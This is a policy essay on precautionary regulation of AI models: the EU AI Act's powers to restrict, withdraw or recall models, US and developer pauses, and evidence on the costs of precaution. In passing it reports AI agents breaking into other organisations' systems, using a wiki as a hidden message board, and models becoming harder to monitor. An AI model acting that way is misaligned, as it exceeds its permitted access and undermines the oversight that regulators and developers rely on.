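Once a model is on the EU market, the AI Act lets its provider add customers without further permission. If the model turns out to be dangerous, someone has to be able to stop it. Withdrawal ends further supply, while recall means getting back or disabling what the provider has already supplied.

An authority with the power to stop a model needs a way to receive evidence, a threshold for how much is enough, and someone to make the decision by a deadline. The company needs a way to appeal and a way to return to the market once it has fixed the problem.

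Aviation regulators used their power to ground aircraft on the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the type in March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU's followed a day later, largely because the accidents looked alike. The American regulator at first saw no basis for a grounding, but ordered one the day after the EU did, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. It let the aircraft fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software. Waiting for evidence of a link meant that the American regulator acted two days later than China's. With a language model, the wait could be months because there is no wreckage to examine.

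### How evidence reaches the AI Office

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, also has separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on someone else's model, and confidential reports from whistleblowers.

These channels matter because companies may report incidents late or not at all. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from "a corporate blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, although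 OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have had to file a report. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss may not have to be reported. From a precautionary point of view, that is a weakness, because near misses provide evidence of danger before harm occurs.

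Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This low threshold is the Act's nearest equivalent to a precautionary trigger, but an alert only opens an inquiry.

### From a letter to a fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as an escalating sequence backed by fines.

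| Article | What the EU can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The information is needed to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The documents were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Request measures, up to recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

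Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the company (RGPD, *Article 91*).

If the information a provider supplies is not good enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can also demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

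Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

The maximum fine is large but equals only about 11 days' revenue. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model, would lose more from withdrawing the model for over 55 days than from the maximum fine. Disobeying a withdrawal order could in theory be cheaper, although the Commission could presumably fine the company again and its customers might leave.

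### What the wording requires for a recall

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from a provider. The first is compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The second is mitigation, such as a better filter, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The third is restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

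The requirement of serious and substantiated concern appears only in the clause on mitigation. A restriction or recall, like every measure, must be "necessary and appropriate", but the text requires no prior evaluation and sets no standard of proof. On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to make a company improve its filter than to make it recall the whole model. This reverses Alan Randall's rule that a more drastic remedy calls for stronger evidence.

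A court would probably not accept the literal reading in full. EU law requires measures to be proportionate whether or not an article mentions it, so the Commission would have to explain why nothing milder would work, and an evaluation is the obvious way to do that. But making an evaluation compulsory would let a provider block a recall by refusing access to its model, and would force the Commission to keep testing a model that someone had already used to carry out an attack.

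The first clause also has a gap, because it omits Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a company's risk assessment is poor but its paperwork is in order, the Commission cannot use that clause to demand a better assessment. It has to evaluate the model and find serious concern, restrict the model, or fine the company without doing either.

Article 93 sets no deadline for a decision and describes no general procedure for returning a model to the market. The closest alternative is a settlement, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

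Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists providers' procedural rights under Article 94, which borrows from the EU's general rules on product safety checks. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, or less in an emergency. It can then appeal to the EU courts, but the measure stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

### A rule that acts on plausible concern

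European food law gives authorities a more openly precautionary power. Under the general food regulation of 2002, they may adopt provisional measures while they gather more evidence if an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. They must keep the measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

Suppose a company building laboratory software on Larch, the imaginary model, reports that Larch gave a user a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus. The company cannot share everything it saw, and Larch's maker says the user was an expert who supplied the difficult parts. The concern is plausible, because there is a mechanism and a specific event, but it is hardly substantiated. A rule like the one for food would let the AI Office suspend Larch before testing it, whereas the mitigation clause of Article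 93 would require the office to test Larch first.

Whether the AI Office should suspend a model before evaluating it depends on how often such alarms are right and how much harm the model could do. Suppose the office receives 100 alarms, two of them about models that are dangerous, and each evaluation takes six weeks. If it always suspends first, users lose 588 weeks' use of safe models, and the public avoids 12 weeks' exposure to dangerous ones. Suspending first is then worthwhile only if a dangerous model does more than 49 times as much harm in a week as a safe one does good. That is probably true of a model that might help start a pandemic, but probably not of one that gives poor legal advice.

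Faster evaluation helps whether the authority suspends a model first or tests it first. If testing took one week instead of six, suspending first would block only 98 weeks of safe use, and testing first would allow only two weeks of dangerous use, though the ratio would still be 49. So the number of competent testers may matter as much as the wording of the threshold. A suspension that lapsed automatically after, say, 30 days would give the authority a reason to test quickly, as long as it had enough testers to finish in time.

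### The record since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Accounts differ on when it first used them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date, reporting on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week. Some accounts give 1 September, but the Commission only confirmed the requests that day, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

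Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

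On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of recall in public over particular incidents.

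In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent formal requests. The requests matter legally because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after information gathered under Article 91, which excludes voluntary disclosures, has proved insufficient.

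*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the evidence on which every other power depends may be shrinking.

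By 6 December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, no restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act had become public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was considering formal investigations, which could open in December or January, but its spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

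One possible reason for the Commission's slowness is legal doubt. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Another possible reason is that providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

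Another constraint is a shortage of staff. In May, Christoph said that the unit supervising models with systemic risk was small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its results could be useful evidence, but Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92.

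The delay is also fairly normal for the Commission. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, and fined it two years later. That pace would be far too slow for a model that was helping people attack hospitals, though it may be acceptable for deceptive design on a website.

In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

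However, taking the public versions off sale would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the companies' internal tests would have continued. A recall order also would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A power only to remove models from the market therefore comes too late to prevent some of the harms that most concern supporters of precaution.

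### Faster decisions in Washington

The EU has published rules but has not yet used the strongest of them. The US government acted much faster in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after launch, although the government had published no threshold for intervening. The rules that followed are still largely secret.

The Trump administration has since introduced a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto AI model licensing system". As of October the administration had not released the text, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the AI Office, which needs access to American models to evaluate them. A secret threshold also makes an appeal difficult, because a company can't easily show that it met a standard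 it isn't allowed to read.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These experts might notice a problem months before a regulator would, but under a voluntary accord neither they nor anyone else could order the company to stop.

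Other authorities have acted under older laws, as Italy's data-protection regulator did when it suspended ChatGPT in 2023. Britain has no dedicated power to halt a frontier model, although a parliamentary committee has called for one.

### Developers' promises to stop

Developers can stop a model sooner than any government can, because they see the evidence first and need nobody's permission. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have made a similar promise.

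Each company sets its own threshold for stopping a model and can change it. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company's promise to stop is therefore weakest under heavy competition, when the public would most need it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It is less convincing for a long pause, which would harm a rival far more than losing a few recruits.

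Anthropic announced a limited pause of its own in November 2026. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

### Slowing the frontier by law

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would include ways to check that other countries are slowing down too. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask for a pause.

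Amodei's proposals have become more specific over the year. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for government power to block dangerous models. In September he called for a slowdown. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

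The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build its successor faster than the last one did. The time between models may then shrink until nobody can test one before the next arrives. The table shows how many generations a company could complete in a year if each model had to wait before working on its successor, assuming that every generation is strong enough to trigger the wait.

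| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At a pace of two models a year, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes almost no difference. Longer waits matter mainly if development speeds up. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked, whereas a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The proposal therefore guards against faster development, and is a relatively small burden if development doesn't speed up.

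The wait is also more precautionary than Article 93 in that it would apply to every much stronger model, without anyone having to substantiate a concern. But someone would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The time would be useful only if someone spent it testing the model, which is presumably why Amodei combines the wait with embedded evaluators.

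The power to block training depends even more on details that do not exist yet. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a rival proposal from OpenAI for specifying how federal law would override state law much more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the system would rely. Amodei's plan needs them too. Blocking a training run also means judging a model before it exists, so the evidence would have to come from its predecessors, the planned amount of computing and the developer's safety record.

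### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An established company can usually afford auditors and compliance lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so it may welcome rules that look like a burden.

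The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs that burden small companies more, although limiting the law to frontier developers would spare most of them. A wait of 60 to 90 days should hurt the leading company most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. The power to block training could favour established companies or restrain them, depending on who sets the criteria. If Anthropic's staff largely wrote the tests, critics would have good reason to be suspicious.

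Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the plan to do the company much damage, which slightly weakens the claim that it is a sacrifice. But the price had fallen the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence about a law that Congress has not passed. A company can also profit from a rule that protects the public, as makers of seat belts did.

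### The case for a general pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so.

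The 2025 statement is a strict version of the precautionary principle. The activity stops by default, and those who want to resume it must supply the evidence. Its supporters can argue that nobody may be able to withdraw a system that has escaped human control. They can also argue that a fixed waiting period, such as 90 days, ends even if researchers have learned nothing, whereas this prohibition would end only when someone supplied the evidence.

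The main difficulty with a prohibition that lasts until scientists reach a consensus on safety is that they might never reach one, particularly if they could not study the systems in question. The prohibition would then be permanent. A pause limited to training might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, because companies could go on buying chips in the meantime.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

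The first reason is strongest against a pause by one country alone. It is weaker against an agreement that all the leading countries could verify, but no such agreement exists. It also counts somewhat against Amodei's own slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, since Chinese developers also make their own advances. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries.

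Losing AI's benefits is a real drawback of pausing, but it matters less if the alternative is an irreversible catastrophe, so this reason depends heavily on the third. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Supporters of the 2025 statement would start only once scientists broadly agreed that it could. These positions place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The evidence about superintelligence is likely to remain inconclusive for some time, and until it improves, development could continue under Amodei's rule but not under theirs.

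## What precaution costs

Anyone who wants to pause AI or suspend a single model has to consider what people would lose in the meantime. The earlier calculations assumed a value for D, the loss from holding back a safe model. Some of the best evidence about its actual value comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in 2023.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, generated inaccurate information about real people and did not check users' ages (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation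 of the processing*). OpenAI blocked access from Italy on 31 March.

The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, rather than the precautionary principle. It believed OpenAI was already breaking the law, so it did not have to argue from uncertainty. But its procedure was precautionary, because it suspended the service before completing its investigation.

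The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data, let people object to that use, let them correct or delete false statements about themselves, and ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults. The other two conditions, a publicity campaign and a plan for proper age checks, could follow in May. Chan (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI said it had met the regulator's demands.

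The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled that Italy had no jurisdiction, without clearing OpenAI of wrongdoing. The suspension had more effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with producing a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. Studies of the suspension omit these benefits and measure only what Italians lost.

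### Lost code and lower share prices

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gives the most dramatic estimate. It reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the suspension. The figure is based on records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and covers only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a typical day, and the suspension cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and releases soon recovered.

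A year later the two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the suspension and four after it. Italians' overall output did not change significantly, although they resolved about a third fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their code. This may be because beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

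In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and estimated that the suspension reduced Italians' output by 6.4%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 10%. Output returned to normal afterwards. Over four weeks, a 6.4% loss amounts to little more than one working day per programmer. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, but the evidence for that is weaker.

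These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each one did in a week. The longer study is probably the better guide to a month-long suspension, although its weekly estimates show a clear drop only in the first and fourth weeks. Both studies cover only public projects, and both may understate the value of generative AI as a whole, because Italians could still use GitHub's own coding assistant or reach ChatGPT through software that hid their location.

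Investors seem to have expected much larger losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost the most. The Italian stock market did not change significantly, so the 9% is a difference between companies, not a loss to the economy.

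A 9% fall in share prices is also too large for four weeks without ChatGPT to explain. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce its value by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, which would fit with share prices not notably recovering in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Or something else may have hurt the same companies at the same time.

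In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence of lost work among financial analysts. They found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

Together, the studies suggest that suspending one chatbot for a month in 2023 did modest damage. They give a poor estimate of D today because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. A similar suspension would disrupt more work, particularly if it covered every capable model at once.

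### AI products that reached Europe late

Rules can also deprive people of AI products that no regulator has suspended, if companies launch them late or stay out of the market. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, compared releases of advanced language models in Europe and the United States. Markeviciute (2026) reports that 11% of the models reached Europe late or not at all, and that GovAI attributes this mainly to data-protection rules.

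Those delays seem to have become rarer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in either place in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies had become better at compliance and that regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies. Companies released some specialised models only to selected organisations, but this was staged release rather than a response to European law.

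The reasons for late or missing services vary:

| Service | Main legal obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Data protection | Reached the EU in July, nearly four months after its American launch |
| Meta's training on public posts, 2024 | Data protection | Paused for almost a year, then resumed with stronger safeguards |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Competition law | Withheld from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU |
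| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US export controls | Switched off for everyone for 18 days |

None of these laws is a precautionary rule about AI, except arguably the American order. Apple blamed its delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said the European Commission had rejected all its proposals for complying. Companies have an interest in blaming laws they want to weaken, so their explanations are not independent evidence of what caused a delay.

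There is much less evidence that the AI Act has held products back. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked a delay at OpenAI to the Act in November 2024, but none of the Act's duties applied until the following February. At most, the company was preparing for them or was unsure what they would require. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for nine months by the end of GovAI's 2026 period, apparently without delaying a public release. But the Commission could not yet enforce them, and most high-risk duties still don't apply. GovAI's count also doesn't cover smaller companies that may have dropped a hiring tool or medical product because they expected compliance to be too expensive.

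### The record of false alarms

Older technologies have longer records. The European Environment Agency found no robust example of needless restriction for its 2001 collection, so it included a systematic search in the 2013 sequel. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found only four genuine false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

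The four genuine cases were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a feared return of a maize disease in the United States, and swine flu in 1976. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research found that the mechanism did not apply to people. The swine flu case shows that a needless precaution can injure people as well as waste money. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

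The review examined 88 claims that a precautionary measure was needless, so the 4 it confirmed don't show how often such measures are needless overall. Some needless restrictions may never have drawn criticism. The review does show that critics often call an alarm false too early, and that lesson applies fairly well to AI. GPT-2 now looks like a false alarm, but the absence of a disaster from a recent model is much weaker evidence that the alarm about it was false.

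### Deaths after Japan closed its nuclear plants

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 led Japan to close all its other nuclear plants within 14 months. Imported fossil fuels replaced their output, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

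Electricity prices rose more in the regions of Japan that had relied more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people consumed and how many more died in very cold weather. They calculated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

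A research brief by Neidell and colleagues compares such an extrapolation with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concludes that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident. But the evacuation was itself a precaution, and more people might have died of radiation without it. The estimate also leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by the extra fossil fuels and any further accident that the shutdown prevented. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

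The closest parallel in AI would be a sudden order to switch off models that hospitals or power companies relied on. The order might harm people who had no connection with the original danger, and users might turn to something worse, such as an open-weight model without safeguards. The parallel is weak for a new model that nobody uses yet. Closing the plants also did not make the deaths unavoidable, since the government could have subsidised heating for poorer households.

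### Delay in approving medicines

Medicines offer the best evidence on both errors, allowing harmful products and delaying useful ones. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new medicines worked.

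The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching American patients, from over 40 a year to about 16. His critics replied that the decline had started earlier, and that many of the missing medicines would not have worked. Counting medicines can't settle that dispute, because the count gives useless and life-saving ones equal weight.

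From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the regulator hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to medicines had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that medicines approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. On these figures, slow review had done more harm than faster review did.

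However, the deadlines that came with the fees may have done some harm. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. More reviewers can reduce both errors, whereas a deadline may reduce one only by increasing the other. The AI Office's shortage of testers could therefore make the drawbacks of precaution greater than they need to be.

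The size of these losses can't be used to estimate the losses from delaying AI. Clinical trials measure how much good a medicine does, so researchers can calculate the harm from a year's delay. No one has comparable figures for a general-purpose model. A patient without a new cancer drug may also have no alternative, while someone without the newest model can usually use one that is a few months older. D is then only the difference between the two models. The exception would be a model that could do something valuable no earlier model could, such as finding a treatment for a fatal disease.

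### The critics' strongest case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, set out the broad objection in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It argued that restricting AI before anyone has shown harm would slow development, worsen products, raise prices and weaken economic growth. The paper predates ChatGPT, so it is a forecast about regulation in general, not an assessment of today's models. But its main point, that a product nobody develops has no users to complain about losing it, still matters.

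Small losses also add up. Suppose AI would raise economic growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and a rule delayed all use of AI by one year. Output would then stay about 0.6% lower than without the delay. In an economy the size of the EU's, roughly €18 trillion, that is more than €100 billion every year. This is the strongest reason for assigning D a high value when a restriction is broad.

Bronwyn Howell makes a different objection in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets. She argues that European and American AI rules borrow risk-management methods that grew out of the precautionary principle. These methods suit tools with a defined purpose, whose failures engineers can list in advance. A generative model interacts with millions of people in ways its developer can't foresee,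 so the developer faces uncertainty rather than measurable risk. A risk assessment may then cost a lot and reassure people without making them safer.

Howell has identified a real weakness, which Ziosi and colleagues also found when examining safety cases. But her objection applies better to lists of risks and uses than to precaution as a whole. A developer can start with a small group of users or keep the ability to switch a model off without foreseeing every danger, and if anything, uncertainty makes those measures more valuable.

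Critics also say that restriction entrenches large companies. The Italian share prices offer some support, since small and new companies lost the most. Bertomeu and colleagues think ChatGPT had been helping these companies catch up with larger rivals. This evidence covers companies that use AI. For those that build it, the nearest evidence comes from the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the law took effect in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

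A precautionary law could have a similar effect on AI developers. Limiting it to the frontier, as in Amodei's proposals, would spare most small companies, but the law could still protect the existing leaders from the next serious challenger.

Whether development will move to less careful places depends on what the law restricts. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers work, so a company can't escape it by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco, only by giving up European customers. A ban on training in one country is much easier to escape. There is little direct evidence of such moves so far. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, but they were ahead before the Act existed, so their location isn't evidence that the Act drove development away.

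### How supporters would limit the cost

Supporters of precaution can accept much of this and still defend narrower rules. A filter that blocks help with pathogens doesn't delay a translation tool or a coding assistant, so the €100 billion calculation doesn't apply to it. But narrow rules miss dangers that nobody thought of, as the nudification apps showed.

Time limits reduce the harm a mistaken restriction can do. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT did little harm partly because it ended after four weeks, once OpenAI had met published conditions. A company that does not cooperate can remain blocked for much longer. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the Garante's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, was still in force in March 2026.

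A verifiable international agreement would address the fear that cautious countries will fall behind. Governments can also prepare on their own, and *Radical Optionality* recommends that they start building the capacity to regulate transformative AI now. Hiring evaluators costs far less than delaying models, and it is useful even if the alarming forecasts are wrong.

Others would rather rely on liability. In another theoretical paper, Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many situations, though it works poorly for catastrophes that developers could not afford to pay for.

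The strongest reply is that most estimates of what precaution costs leave out the harm it prevents. The Italian studies counted the code that programmers didn't write, but not the personal data that OpenAI would have misused. Harm that isn't prevented can also last for generations. Public-health experts in the United States warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but it was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021. Judging an earlier ban only by its cost to the oil industry would ignore the harm it would have prevented. A fair comparison has to include both the losses a restriction causes and the harm it prevents. This doesn't show that a given AI restriction is worthwhile, since the harm might never have occurred anyway.

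### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman include both in their economic model. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back.

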